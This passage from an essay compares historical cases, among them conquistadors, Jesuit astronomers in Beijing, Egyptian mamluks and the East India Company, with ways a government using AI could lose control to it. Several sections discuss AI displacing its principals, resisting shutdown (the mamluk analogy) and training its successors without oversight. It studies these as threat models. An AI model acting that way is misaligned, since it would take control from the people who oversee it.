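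The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala discovered this sooner. They joined the conquistador Pedro de Alvarado in a war against another Maya people, the K'iche', and then rebelled against him. Their king Cahí Ymox led a second revolt between 1533 and 1535. Dyck cites recent work that presents these uprisings as evidence that the Spanish victory in Guatemala was far from decisive. But the Kaqchikel rebelled only after their strongest local rival had lost, so they had fewer potential allies.

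### Sharman and the question of military superiority

In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution because they won local allies and, above all, because they deferred to strong states in Asia and Africa. He disputes the well-known theory that constant warfare in Europe produced a *military revolution* of gunpowder weapons, new tactics and stronger states that allowed Europeans to conquer other continents. He argues that the features that defined this revolution in Europe were absent from European expeditions overseas. Massed musketeers protected by pikemen, for example, hardly ever fought outside Europe.

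Sharman developed the argument in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). According to the summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. Diseases helped them in the Americas, and they ruled the seas by default because the land-based powers of Asia and Africa were largely indifferent to war and trade at sea.

Kokotajlo uses Albuquerque to show that a small force can succeed without an epidemic. But if Sharman is right, Albuquerque succeeded mostly because the great empires had little interest in what he wanted. The rulers of the ports did fight him, and he won many battles on land. But the Mughal and Ming empires remained stronger than the Portuguese for generations, and the Portuguese had to stay on good terms with the rulers around them.

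In his *Book Review* of *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist William Zartman finds the attack on the old theory persuasive but complains that Sharman offers no proper theory to replace it. Other critics think Sharman underrates European finance and sea power, which later helped the British East India Company conquer much of India. Kokotajlo rates Portuguese ships, cannons and armour as already somewhat better than those of their enemies around 1510. Good ships also let a small force choose where to fight and leave when it was losing, a considerable advantage against a larger army.

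Some critics make the opposite objection about the Americas, that Kokotajlo and Sharman both underrate the gap in technology. One military historian has described Native American military technology as thousands of years behind that of farming societies in Europe and Asia. Horses may have mattered most. Europeans had taken centuries to learn how infantry could withstand a cavalry charge, and in Peru small groups of horsemen routed thousands of soldiers who had never faced cavalry. Kokotajlo replies that many conquistadors died in battle, that the expedition was nearly destroyed several times, and that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. His point about armour is fair, but his reply does little to answer the argument about horses.

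To support his argument, he needs cases in which a modest advantage led to a large conquest. The Spanish conquests in the Americas were large, but horses, steel and disease together may have given the Spanish an enormous advantage. The Portuguese had a modest advantage in the Indian Ocean and took a modest amount of territory there. No case clearly meets both conditions, although Mexico comes close if horses and smallpox mattered less than critics think.

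### Failed expeditions and the meaning of conquest

These cases may reflect selection bias, because successful conquerors like Cortés are much better known than the men who failed. Kokotajlo replies that three spectacular conquests by people from one small region, within about thirty years, can't be a coincidence. He also predicted from the first two cases that there would be a third, and found Albuquerque when he searched for one. This method is better than hand-picking all three cases, but he was looking for a success and would have noticed failures only by accident.

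Quite a few conquistadors failed. Asked about them at his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. Dyck discusses two ventures that went badly. In 1534, Pedro de Alvarado set out from Guatemala to take the northern part of the Inca Empire. Many of the indigenous people he had forced to join him died in the snow of the Andes, and by the time he got through, another conquistador had already founded a Spanish town at Quito. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556.

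Most of these expeditions failed because of hunger, weather or rival Spaniards, so we can learn little from them about how often a small force would lose to a powerful state. A better comparison is the Maya, who lived in many small states and gave the Spaniards much more trouble than the Aztecs or the Incas did. There was no Maya emperor to take hostage and no capital whose fall would end the war. Centralisation had made the two empires strong, but it also let Pizarro give orders to millions of people through one prisoner. If this carries over to AI, a government that runs everything through one system would be easier to capture than one with many independent offices, even if the first is more efficient.

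One reader who knew the newer histories told Kokotajlo that the Europeans, with a great deal of local help, had destroyed two fairly new and very unpopular empires but hadn't conquered these places. Most of the inhabitants, the reader said, came under Spanish control only much later. Restall similarly argues that the conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that, by this standard, Alexander the Great didn't conquer Persia. He thinks the important date is when people lose their last realistic chance to throw the newcomers out, even if the worst consequences come a century later.

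This is close to the definition of control as influence that others can no longer reverse, and it explains the dispute better than the word "conquest" does. But it is still hard to date when Spanish influence became irreversible. The Mexica had lost their chance to reverse it by August 1521. In Peru, Manco Inca was destroying Spanish columns in 1536, four years after Cajamarca, and his followers had good reason to think they could win. The Tlaxcalans probably had their best chance in the summer of 1520, but they used it to defeat the Mexica.

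## Advisers, slave soldiers and trading companies in the service of rulers

An AI system usually gets into a ministry because the ministry wants it there. Its position is therefore closer to that of a foreign expert at court or a hired army than to that of the conquistadors, whom nobody in Mexico or Peru had hired. Many rulers have employed such experts and armies. Some kept control for generations, while others lost their thrones to the people they had employed.

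### The Jesuit astronomers in Beijing

Chinese emperors needed accurate astronomy because their government used it to produce an official calendar and choose lucky times for ceremonies, and mistakes reflected badly on the emperor. By the early seventeenth century, the Ming court knew that its predictions had become unreliable. The Jesuits, a Catholic order, had come to China to win converts, and they offered European astronomy to gain access. *The Chinese Heaven*, from the Museum of the History of Science, points out that they could get official posts only because China already had a long tradition of state astronomy.

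On 21 June 1629, an eclipse over Beijing allowed the court to compare predictions by Chinese, Muslim and Jesuit astronomers. Di Serego Alighieri and Corsi (2020) checked all three against a modern reconstruction by NASA. They argue, against current opinion, that the Jesuits came closest, and that this helped persuade the emperor to reform the calendar by Western methods. But *Under the starry coat of astronomy* quotes the astrophysicist Jean-Marc Bonnet-Bidaud on an eclipse whose maximum the Chinese bureau predicted to within a minute, while the Jesuits' prediction was ten minutes early. The Jesuits were probably more accurate overall, but only modestly.

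The Jesuit Johann Adam Schall took charge of the Astronomical Bureau in 1644, when the Manchus captured Beijing and founded the Qing dynasty. From 1645, the title page of every calendar stated that it followed "the new Western method". The Jesuits wanted to change the court's beliefs, but Schall's office also had to pick lucky times and places for rituals. *Revisiting the Calendar Case (1664-1669)* (Jami 2015) reports that another Jesuit complained to Rome in 1649 that Schall was putting astronomy at the service of superstition.

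Schall's safety depended on the emperor's favour. Yang Guangxian, a scholar with no official post, attacked the Jesuits in 1659 without success, but the emperor died in 1661 and left a small boy, Kangxi, as his heir. In 1664 Kangxi's four regents accepted Yang's charge of sedition and arrested Schall. Yang also accused Schall's bureau of choosing an unlucky time for a baby prince's burial, and blamed this for the later deaths of the prince's mother and the emperor. The proposed sentence was death by dismemberment for Schall and seven other officials. An earthquake the next day may be one reason the regents reviewed the sentence. They pardoned Schall for his past service but had five Christian astronomers beheaded. Meynard's *Science, Politics and Religion* records that 25 missionaries were also expelled to Canton.

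The court could get rid of the Jesuits, but its calendar got worse without them. Yang reluctantly took over the bureau and went back to older methods. In 1668 his own calendar expert admitted several mistakes in the next year's calendar. Kangxi, by then in his teens, consulted Schall's former assistant Ferdinand Verbiest, who had kept up his astronomy under house arrest. Verbiest suggested a simple test in which he would predict the length of a rod's shadow on three consecutive days and officials would measure it. He passed this test and several more, and in 1669 Kangxi put him in charge of the calendar. Two months later the emperor arrested Oboi, the regent who had taken all power for himself. Jami thinks Kangxi used astronomy to try out his authority, so this was partly a case of exploitation, directed against a rival at court.

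The Jesuits' influence peaked under Kangxi. In 1692 he issued a decree allowing people to practise and teach Christianity (The China Project, *When Christianity was tolerated in early Qing China*, 2021). The pope then forbade Chinese Catholics to take part in traditional rites for their ancestors and for Confucius. Kangxi regarded this as foreign interference and turned against the missions, and his son banned Christianity in 1724. But the court kept the missionaries whose skills it wanted. Jesuit astronomers worked in Beijing from 1601 until 1805, about eighty years after the ban (Udias, 1994).

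In one respect the Jesuits resembled an AI that makes itself useful to gain trust for a goal of its own, although they made little secret of their goal. The court adopted their astronomy but resisted their religion. It could do this partly because an official who understood none of Verbiest's mathematics could still check his predictions by measuring a shadow. A ruler who asked the Jesuits which ministers to trust would have had no comparable way to test their advice.

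### A pilot in Japan and two sailors in Hawaii

William Adams, an English ship's pilot, reached Japan in 1600 aboard a Dutch ship with about two dozen sick and starving survivors. Portuguese Jesuits urged the authorities to execute them as pirates. Tokugawa Ieyasu, who was about to win control of the country, questioned Adams instead and learned how bitterly Europe's Protestants and Catholics were divided. Adams later built him two European-style ships, taught him some geometry and advised him on trade. Ieyasu gave him an estate and made him a direct retainer, but for years refused to let him go home to his wife and children in England.

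Ieyasu never depended on Adams alone. He already had a Jesuit interpreter, and Portuguese, Spanish, Dutch and Chinese merchants competed for his favour. When the interpreter had to leave Japan in 1610, Adams took over some of his work. Adams's influence depended on Ieyasu's personal goodwill. After Ieyasu died in 1616, his son restricted English and Dutch merchants to two ports, and Adams couldn't talk him out of it.

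John Young and Isaac Davis had even less choice about serving a king. In 1790 a Hawaiian chief seized a small American ship and killed everyone aboard except Davis. Kamehameha, who ruled part of the island of Hawaii, detained Young, the boatswain of another ship, so that he couldn't carry the news back. After the two men tried and failed to escape, they helped Kamehameha use the captured ship's guns, first on Maui that year, and trained his men to fight with firearms. By 1810 Kamehameha ruled all the islands.

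Kamehameha's rivals soon had guns and foreign gunners too, so Young and Davis gave him only a temporary lead. The two men received land, married into chiefly families and held high office, with Young governing the island of Hawaii for about a decade. But they depended on the king for their position, and neither had an army of his own. Davis died of poisoning in 1810, apparently because he had warned another ruler about a plot by some of Kamehameha's chiefs.

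Foreigners eventually overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893. By then American and European residents owned most of the sugar plantations and had an armed militia, which had already forced one king to accept a new constitution. American marines landed during the coup. The residents had property, weapons and the backing of a foreign state, none of which Young and Davis had. An observer in 1819, when Kamehameha died, could reasonably have concluded that using foreign knowledge had been a complete success for the Hawaiian crown.

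### The slave soldiers of Egypt

Mamluks were soldiers whom Muslim rulers bought as boys, mostly from Turkish peoples of the steppe, and trained for years. In theory, a boy with no local family would be loyal to the master who raised and promoted him. Al-Salih Ayyub, the Ayyubid sultan of Egypt from 1240 to 1249, relied on them heavily.

Al-Salih had good reason to know the risks. Lev reports in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (2023) that most of his own mamluks deserted him before he came to power in Egypt. He then took the throne by conspiring against his brother with another prince's former mamluks. Al-Salih later arrested their commander, confiscated the land grants that supported them and gave the grants to his own mamluks. This new group was also dangerous, and by 1241 most of his senior officers came from it.

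Al-Salih died in November 1249, while Egypt was fighting a crusade led by Louis IX of France. His widow Shajar al-Durr, a former slave, helped keep the death secret while his son Turanshah travelled to Egypt. The Egyptians won and captured Louis. Turanshah boasted of the victory, which briefly strengthened his position. But he gave the best posts to friends he had brought with him and broke a promise to grant Alexandria to Aqtay, who led the mamluk regiment known as the Bahriyya. One chronicler claims that, when drunk, Turanshah would slice the tops off candles and announce that he would do the same to the Bahriyya. Some members of the regiment killed him early in May 1250.

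Some writers on AI present this as a medieval failure of alignment, the attempt to make an AI's goals match those of its makers. In their version, masters carefully trained their servants to be loyal, but the servants became better at their jobs than anyone else and rebelled as soon as someone threatened to remove them. This account resembles the argument that an AI would resist being switched off.

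The details fit less well, because the mamluks could kill a sultan but needed other people's consent to replace him. El-Merheb (2024), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, finds signs that free-born officers joined or at least tolerated the coup. One chronicle mentions 23 conspirators and describes sergeants calming the regular troops by telling them the attack was for the best. Husam al-Din, a veteran commander whom Turanshah had dismissed, had cavalry nearby but did not intervene. The plotters then offered the leading posts to members of the old sultan's circle, made Shajar al-Durr the ruler and appointed an officer named Aybak to command the army. They soon added a six-year-old Ayyubid prince as co-ruler to preserve the appearance of Ayyubid rule.

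Lev also doubts that the Bahriyya were the superb and united force of legend. He describes the mamluk regiments of the time as "small fragmented groups of soldiers of fortune". The claim that the Bahriyya won the decisive battle against the French comes from a chronicler who wanted to portray the mamluks as the old sultan's true heirs, and Lev finds nothing to corroborate it. They didn't stay united after the coup. Aybak had Aqtay killed in 1254, Shajar al-Durr had Aybak killed in 1257, and she was murdered soon afterwards. Baybars, one of Turanshah's killers, became sultan only in 1260, by murdering his predecessor.

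So the coup is weak evidence that highly capable servants will coordinate to overthrow their masters. It is better evidence about whom such servants are loyal to. The soldiers had killed al-Salih's son, but they still honoured al-Salih's memory. When they led one of his old enemies past his tomb after winning a later battle, they called out to their dead master to look. Years of training had made them loyal to him personally rather than to his dynasty or the law. Forethought worries about the same weakness in military robots trained to obey a head of state.

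The later Mamluk sultans bought and trained the next generation of slave soldiers themselves, and their state lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. This has a closer parallel in AI, because a company that lets its AI train the next model also hands over the training of the next generation. If the company stops checking the results, it may lose the chance to correct a mistake in the first generation.

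### The Frankish mayors of the palace

The mayors of the palace were local nobles who ran the royal household for the Merovingian kings of the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany. They brought the kings no new technology, but their office gave them a say in who received land and who saw the king, and several kings came to the throne as children. In 687 the mayor Pippin of Herstal defeated his main rivals in battle and became the most powerful man in the kingdom. When the king died in 737, Pippin's son Charles Martel did not appoint a new one, and he ruled without a king until his own death four years later.

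Even so, the family waited until 751 to take the crown. An earlier mayor, Grimoald, had put his own son on the throne in the mid-seventh century, and other nobles had killed Grimoald for it. Charles's son Pippin the Short prepared more carefully. He asked the pope whether it was right for the Franks to have a king without power, and the pope said it was not. Pippin then sent the last Merovingian king to a monastery. For several generations, the royal title had protected the Merovingian kings, although the mayors commanded the army.

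Most of what people remember about these kings comes from writers who served the new dynasty and wanted its predecessors to look useless. In the 690s a royal court still ruled against a mayor's son in a property dispute, so the kings probably lost control later, and less steadily, than the famous story suggests. The case resembles gradual disempowerment in that each mayor inherited a slightly stronger position and the king formally remained in charge. But the mayors were also ambitious men who fought for power, and a king who noticed and objected would have faced an army.

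### The East India Company in Bengal

English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600, and for more than a century it traded in India with the permission of local rulers. In Bengal, one of the richest Mughal provinces, it dealt with the nawab, a governor who was by then largely independent of the emperor. The Company kept soldiers to guard its trading posts, and it trained Indian recruits to fight in the European style.

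In 1757 a group of Bengali bankers and nobles made a deal with the Company's commander, Robert Clive, to remove the nawab, Siraj-ud-Daula. At the Battle of Plassey, Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but much of the nawab's army stood aside because its commander, Mir Jafar, was in the plot. Mir Jafar became nawab and owed the Company enormous sums. When he couldn't pay, the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. Like the Tlaxcalans in Mexico, the plotters had used a small foreign force against a rival and then found they couldn't dismiss it.

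Mir Qasim tried to reverse this. He moved his capital away from the Company's base, hired Armenian and European officers to build a modern army, and ended the tax advantages that the Company's traders had over Indian merchants. The Company went to war, and in 1764 it defeated him and his allies, who included the emperor. The next year the emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which then paid for the army that controlled the province. Mir Qasim was able to hire people with the knowledge he lacked, but he started at least three years after Plassey, when he was already in debt to the Company.

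The Company's success in Bengal also made it harder to control from London. In 1765 it began taxing 10 million people, twice the population of England, according to ProMarket, a publication on competition and corporate power. Other estimates are nearer 20 million. By 1770 the Company was in financial crisis. Parliament rescued it and imposed more oversight in 1773 and 1784, ended its trading in 1833, and took over the government of India in 1858. The Company closed in 1874.

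Unlike the nawabs, Parliament could rewrite the Company's charter, pass laws that bound its directors and most of its shareholders, and lend it money when it was desperate. Even so, 101 years passed between Plassey and the Crown's takeover of the Company's power. The takeover did not restore control to Indians, who remained under British rule until 1947. If the comparison holds for AI, a government may be able to rein in the AI companies based in its territory, but other countries that depend on those companies may gain very little from it.

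Several writers have compared AI companies and other technology firms with the Company. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), the political scientist Allison Stanger argues that these firms are repeating colonisation at a faster pace. She compares the Company's gradual advance in India with how quickly DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk first led, entered the American government. But the difference in speed matters less than the fact that DOGE took its authority from a president who could withdraw it, whereas Mir Qasim faced an army when he tried to limit the Company.

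The historian William Dalrymple made a similar comparison in the New York Times in 2026. According to Common Dreams, he thinks today's technology executives have gone further than the Company's men in one way, by moving straight into positions of federal power. He also stresses that the state won in the end. The precedent is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that governments will act early, because in his account Britain acted after the Indian Rebellion of 1857, out of fear that the Company's greed would make it lose its most valuable colony.

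A column in ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, observes that no company has a monopoly on AI, but argues that investors' valuations make sense only if one company eventually gains a monopoly. It adds that several companies competing for power with each other and with the state could make matters worse. Bengal's history partly supports this, since competition between the Company and its French rival was one reason both kept armies in India. But the rivalry also gave Indian rulers someone else to turn to, and they had fewer options after the British defeated the French.

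### Māori, Mexica and Aboriginal Australians

The nawabs already knew the Company well when they had to fight it. In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Claire Zabel considers what a weaker society can do when it meets a stronger one with little warning. She compares the Mexica with the Māori of New Zealand and Aboriginal Australians, partly because of possible parallels with AI. She acknowledges that her main source on the Mexica was a historical novel, and that she learned about the other two from brief reading and conversations with AI systems.

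All three peoples suffered terribly, but Zabel thinks the Māori kept more of their land, culture and legal standing than Aboriginal Australians did. In 1840 many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. They gave up far more sovereignty in the English text than in the Māori text, and the Māori later lost most of their land. But the treaty recognised their rights to the land, whereas the British treated Australia as belonging to nobody.

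She suggests several reasons. The Māori farmed, lived more densely and had chiefs with whom the British could negotiate. They were also useful trading partners and quickly adopted firearms. The chief Hongi Hika visited England in 1820 and brought back several hundred muskets, which he used in raids on other tribes. His rivals hurried to buy their own, and thousands of Māori died before the tribes were more evenly armed. In the wars of the following decades, the British therefore faced experienced opponents with guns and well-designed earthworks. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori drove back an assault by a British force of about 1,700.

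Muskets first helped one tribe exploit others, and later helped many tribes resist the British. But the race to acquire them killed so many people that this history doesn't show that a threatened society should adopt new technology as fast as possible. Gate Pā also didn't decide the war. The British won a battle nearby two months later, and the government confiscated land.

Zabel draws some advice for the weaker side from these cases. It should narrow the gap in technology, act together, learn how the stronger side thinks and is governed, and make clear that a fight would hurt the stronger side, preferably without violence that might provoke reprisals. It also helps to be more valuable as a trading partner than as a conquered people. She considers understanding the other side one of the most reliable of these measures. She thinks the worst outcomes came when newcomers set out to settle or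 conquer from the start and the local people had no resistance to their diseases.

These suggestions are plausible, but three cases are too few to separate so many causes. Britain settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia. By then, the treatment of Aboriginal people had become a scandal in Britain and a humanitarian movement had gained influence there, so the Māori might have done better than Aboriginal Australians even without muskets.

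Zabel is most struck by how hard it is, even in hindsight, to say what Moctezuma should have done. He could have killed Cortés and his men, but this might only have bought time before a worse invasion. Submitting quickly might have saved lives, or it might only have subjected his people to forced labour sooner. A commenter on her essay thought an early alliance was clearly the best choice, because the Spaniards were legalistic and wanted trade. Zabel replied that they wanted gold and labour more than trade, and that the Mexica couldn't easily have known what the Spaniards wanted, especially as Cortés was acting without his king's permission. People still disagree about the right strategy five hundred years later, so a government that meets a new kind of AI shouldn't expect the right strategy to be obvious.

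### The conditions that go with displacement

The four questions from the finance ministry apply to each case. The table describes each case while its outcome was still undecided, so that knowing how it ended doesn't determine the answers.

| Case | Who decided? | Who could dismiss whom? | Who else could supply the knowledge? | Who commanded force and revenue? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
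| Jesuits in Beijing, 1660s | The regents, then Kangxi | The court could dismiss, banish or execute the Jesuits | Chinese and Muslim astronomers, less accurately | The court | Absorption of the astronomy, later resistance to the religion |
| Adams in Japan, 1600s | Ieyasu | Ieyasu could dismiss Adams | Portuguese, Spanish and Dutch visitors | Ieyasu | Absorption |
| Young and Davis in Hawaii, 1790s | Kamehameha | Kamehameha could dismiss both men | Other sailors and traders, also open to his rivals | Kamehameha and his chiefs | Exploitation against rival rulers, then absorption |
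| Mamluks in Egypt, early 1250 | Turanshah, against much of his army | Turanshah could dismiss individuals, but not the regiments | Free-born officers and troops, many of whom he had offended | Mamluk officers held many commands and land grants | Displacement |
| Mayors of the palace, 730s | The mayor | The mayor could leave the throne empty | Rival nobles, whom the mayor's family had defeated | The mayor | Displacement |
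| The Company in Bengal, early 1760s | The nawab, within limits set by the Company | The Company could replace the nawab | European and Armenian officers for hire | Both had armies, and the nawab owed the Company money | Displacement |
| The Company and Parliament, after 1770 | The Company in India, Parliament in London | Parliament could change or end the charter | The Crown's own officials and officers | The Company had an army and Indian taxes, but needed Parliament's help | Absorption, completed in 1858 |
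| Māori and the British, 1840s | Chiefs in most places, the governor in the settlements | Neither side easily | Many traders sold muskets | Chiefs had warriors, and the Crown could send troops and settlers | Slow displacement, with some rights preserved |

Command of armed force best distinguishes the servants who displaced their rulers from those who didn't. The Jesuits, Adams, Young and Davis knew things their rulers didn't, but they had no soldiers who would follow them against the ruler. The servants who displaced their rulers already commanded troops. The mayors had done so for more than sixty years before they took the crown, al-Salih's mamluks for about nine years, and the Company since before Plassey. Money mattered too, although the Company won at Plassey eight years before it gained the right to the province's taxes.

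Keeping armed servants did not by itself lead to a ruler's overthrow. Earlier Ayyubid sultans also had mamluk regiments and died as rulers. In Egypt the mamluks struck during a contested succession, and child kings made it easier for the mayors of the palace to gain power. Plassey began with a plot among Bengali elites. The regency in China was a similar moment of weakness, but the adviser Schall nearly lost his life because his protector was gone and he had no armed force of his own.

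Alternative suppliers seem to have protected rulers less than one might expect. They are most useful while a ruler is still strong enough to switch to them. They helped Ieyasu, who could play Europeans off against one another before any became indispensable, but they came too late for Mir Qasim. The Māori could buy all the muskets they could afford and still lost most of their land to a growing settler population.

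The rulers' formal authority looked much the same in these three cases until they tried to dismiss or restrain those who served them. The regents arrested the head of their Astronomical Bureau and had a few years of bad calendars. Turanshah threatened the Bahriyya, who killed him. Mir Qasim curbed the Company's privileges and lost his province. A government that uses AI could learn more about how much control it still has by switching a system off for a week, while it is still safe to do so, than by checking who signs the decisions.

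The pattern rests on eight well-known episodes, and dramatic cases are easier to find than uneventful ones. Nobody has counted the thousands of foreign experts, palace officials and hired regiments that served quietly and then retired, so the table can't show how often such servants displaced their rulers. It does suggest that a ruler who relies on others only for expertise is in much less danger than one who also gives them command of troops.

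### Where an AI's service differs

By this standard, an AI that only advises officials looks more like Verbiest than like the mamluks. Putting AI in charge of weapons or tax collection would be a much larger step than asking it for forecasts. But an AI adviser differs from a human one in ways that make the comparison less reassuring.

A ruler who banished an adviser could be fairly sure that the adviser's influence at court would shrink. When the regents deported the missionaries, they knew how many there were and where they lived. A government can cancel its contract for an AI, but the same model may go on advising the country's banks and newspapers, and officials who consult it privately on their phones. Fear also restrained human advisers. Schall had seen how the court could punish a man who displeased it, and Adams needed permission to go home. It is unclear whether any threat from a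 ministry would affect an AI's behaviour, though the threat of losing a contract could affect its supplier.

The bigger difference is that an AI in a ministry belongs to a company, which can alter or withdraw it without asking the minister. Adams had no employer in Europe who could order him to change his advice to Ieyasu, at least in his early years. The Jesuits came closest to the AI's position, since they served the emperor and also answered to Rome. A pope's decision ruined an arrangement that had suited Kangxi. But Kangxi could still keep the astronomers he wanted, because they lived in Beijing and the pope had no way to stop them from working, as a company can with its AI.

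## When rulers and institutions blocked new technology

When the regents in Beijing arrested Schall, they lost a good astronomer and had inaccurate calendars for a few years. Some European rulers gave up far more in the nineteenth century. Francis I of Austria rejected a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Russia built very few railways during the thirty-year reign of Nicholas I. More railways would have made both empires richer and raised more tax. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) uses a mathematical model to explain why a ruler might refuse railways anyway.

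### Why a ruler might refuse to get richer

A ruler can spend the extra tax revenue from new technology only if he stays in power. The technology may enrich a rival group, such as factory owners, or bring workers together in cities where they can organise. It can also make unrest harder to predict. A ruler who knows which provinces are restless can station troops there, but after an economic upheaval, unrest may start elsewhere. Acemoglu and Robinson call this risk of losing power the *political replacement effect*.

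In a simplified example with invented numbers, a technology would raise a ruler's revenue from 100 to 120 but lower his chance of staying in power to collect it. His expected revenue from allowing or blocking the technology is the revenue under that choice multiplied by his chance of staying in power.

| Ruler | If he refuses | If he adopts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | Blocks |
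| Secure | 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 0.97 × 120 ≈ 116 | Adopts |
| Weak | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.45 × 120 = 54 | Adopts |

Rulers are most likely to block new technology when they have a good deal of power and some reason to fear losing it, because they stand to lose more from the change than they could gain. A secure ruler can survive the upheaval. A weak ruler may well fall whatever he does, so he allows the technology and profits from it while he can.

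In the full model, citizens decide whether to replace the ruler, and they are more likely to do so if he has denied them a better income. He adopts the technology if

α · P(½ + μ) ≥ P(½ + γμ − (α − 1))

Here α is the factor by which the technology raises output (1.2 in the example). P turns the number in brackets into a probability by setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The ruler's advantage over a challenger is μ if he adopts the technology and γμ if he refuses. The last term, α − 1, is his penalty for refusing, which grows with the income citizens missed.

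With γ = 3 and μ = 0.2, the ruler has a 70% chance of survival if he adopts the technology and 90% if he refuses, like the worried ruler in the table. With α and γ unchanged, rulers block the technology only when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.33. A ruler with no advantage has a 50% chance of survival if he adopts and 30% if he refuses. He has a much stronger reason to adopt than the weak ruler in the simplified example, because he would probably lose power if he refused.

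Income from land can make rulers more likely to block new technology. Suppose the weak ruler in the table also receives 100 from estates worked by serfs, which he would lose along with his throne. Refusing is now worth 0.5 × 200 = 100 and adopting is worth 0.45 × 220 = 99, so he blocks the technology. The country could in principle adopt it and promise to compensate him if he fell, but the people who had overthrown him would have little reason to keep paying.

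A foreign threat has the opposite effect. Suppose a neighbouring state has a one in three chance of conquering the worried ruler's country if he refuses the technology, and a one in five chance if he adopts it. Refusing is then worth 90 × 2/3 = 60 to him and adopting is worth 84 × 4/5 ≈ 67, so he now wants the technology he would block in peacetime.

This fits much of what happened in the nineteenth century. British landowners, who dominated Parliament and could expect to stay powerful for a long time, let industry grow even though it hurt land values. In Russia, Nicholas I took the throne amid an attempted coup, and his nobles lived off serfs. By 1860, industrial output per person was about eight times as high in Britain as in Russia. After Russia lost the Crimean War, the next tsar, Alexander II, freed the serfs and began building railways on a large scale. Industry brought unrest to Russian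 cities and contributed to the revolution of 1905, so the earlier fears of industrialization were reasonable.

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that their reading of these cases is speculative. Nobody measured how secure each ruler was before he made his choice. A tsar who personally appointed every minister could be judged very secure, in which case the model would predict that he welcomed railways. The timing of the reforms is better evidence, because both Russia and Japan changed course soon after foreign powers had exposed their weakness.

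### Ottoman guns and printing presses

The Ottoman sultans adopted firearms quickly. Their infantry, the janissaries, began using them within a few decades of the 1380s, and most carried them by the mid-sixteenth century. Printing took much longer. Jewish refugees from Spain set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, but Muslims there had no press for books in Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic script, until 1727.

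*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) explains this difference by how each technology affected the sultan's legitimacy. People who accept a ruler's right to govern are cheaper to tax. A sultan could use soldiers to force people to obey, or rely on religious scholars, the *ulema*, to secure their loyalty. These scholars taught, judged disputes and gave the Friday sermon in his name. In the sixteenth century, the chief jurist ruled that the tithe, nominally a tenth of the crop, could lawfully be as much as half.

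Guns helped the Ottoman sultan's soldiers win battles and collect taxes. Printing threatened the ulema, the religious scholars whose authority came largely from teaching students in person. If people could learn from cheap books instead, the scholars would have less authority, and their support would be worth less to the sultan.

Western European rulers had less to fear from the press, because they no longer depended so heavily on the Church for support. Universities had been producing books outside the Church's control since the thirteenth century. Banning the press would also have been harder, since a printer in trouble could move to a neighbouring state. More than 110 presses were operating in western Europe by 1480, and cities that had one early later grew faster.

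According to many histories, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. Coşgel and colleagues doubt that this edict existed but still believe the sultans imposed some severe restriction. As evidence, they cite the 1727 permission to print, which compared printing to a bride who would be unveiled and "will not again be hidden".

Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, goes further and treats the ban as a rumour. Her former teacher, the historian Blair (2023), explains how she reached this conclusion. Historians had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz could find only two decrees, and neither was a ban. One, from 1588, protected Europeans who sold Arabic books in the empire, and the other was the 1727 decree permitting printing. She traced the story to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who knew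 no Arabic and offered no evidence. In the late seventeenth century, an Italian count who had lived among the janissaries as a prisoner wrote that the Turks did not print books, but not because of a prohibition.

The Ottoman archives contain no edicts from before 1553, so the missing decree of 1485 proves little by itself. But a ban that lasted until 1727 should have left some evidence of enforcement. In 1701 the authorities closed an Armenian press for spreading Catholic propaganda but left other Armenian presses alone. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) cites two surviving documents about that decision. The government may even have printed its own documents. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) analyses block-printed tax receipts from the 1690s, although forgers may have made them.

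The religious scholars were also less hostile than the theory suggests. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) reports that four of them had the job of checking the new press's books for errors. Others revived the press after its founder, İbrahim Müteferrika, died in 1747. Even with permission to print, Müteferrika and his successors printed only 33 titles in the whole century. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* describes Müteferrika as something of an accident in an environment that was not ready for him.

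Part of the theory survives these objections. The 1727 permission excluded Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and commentary on the Quran, the subjects on which the scholars' authority most depended. This exclusion lasted until 1802. The sultans may therefore have restricted one use of printing, while low demand for printed books explains much of the remaining delay. Governments could similarly welcome AI systems that collect taxes and watch opponents while restricting chatbots that discuss politics with citizens.

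### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

In 1979 Noel Perrin, a professor of English, published *Giving Up the Gun*, which seemed to describe a much clearer case of a society rejecting a technology. Portuguese traders had brought muskets to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon copied and improved them. According to a Kirkus Reviews summary of the book, guns had beaten swords on the battlefield by 1575, and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of European ones. Perrin claimed that after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two hundred years, and he took this as evidence that people can decide to give up a technology. Writers on gun control have repeated the story ever since, often adding that samurai thought guns dishonourable and disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman.

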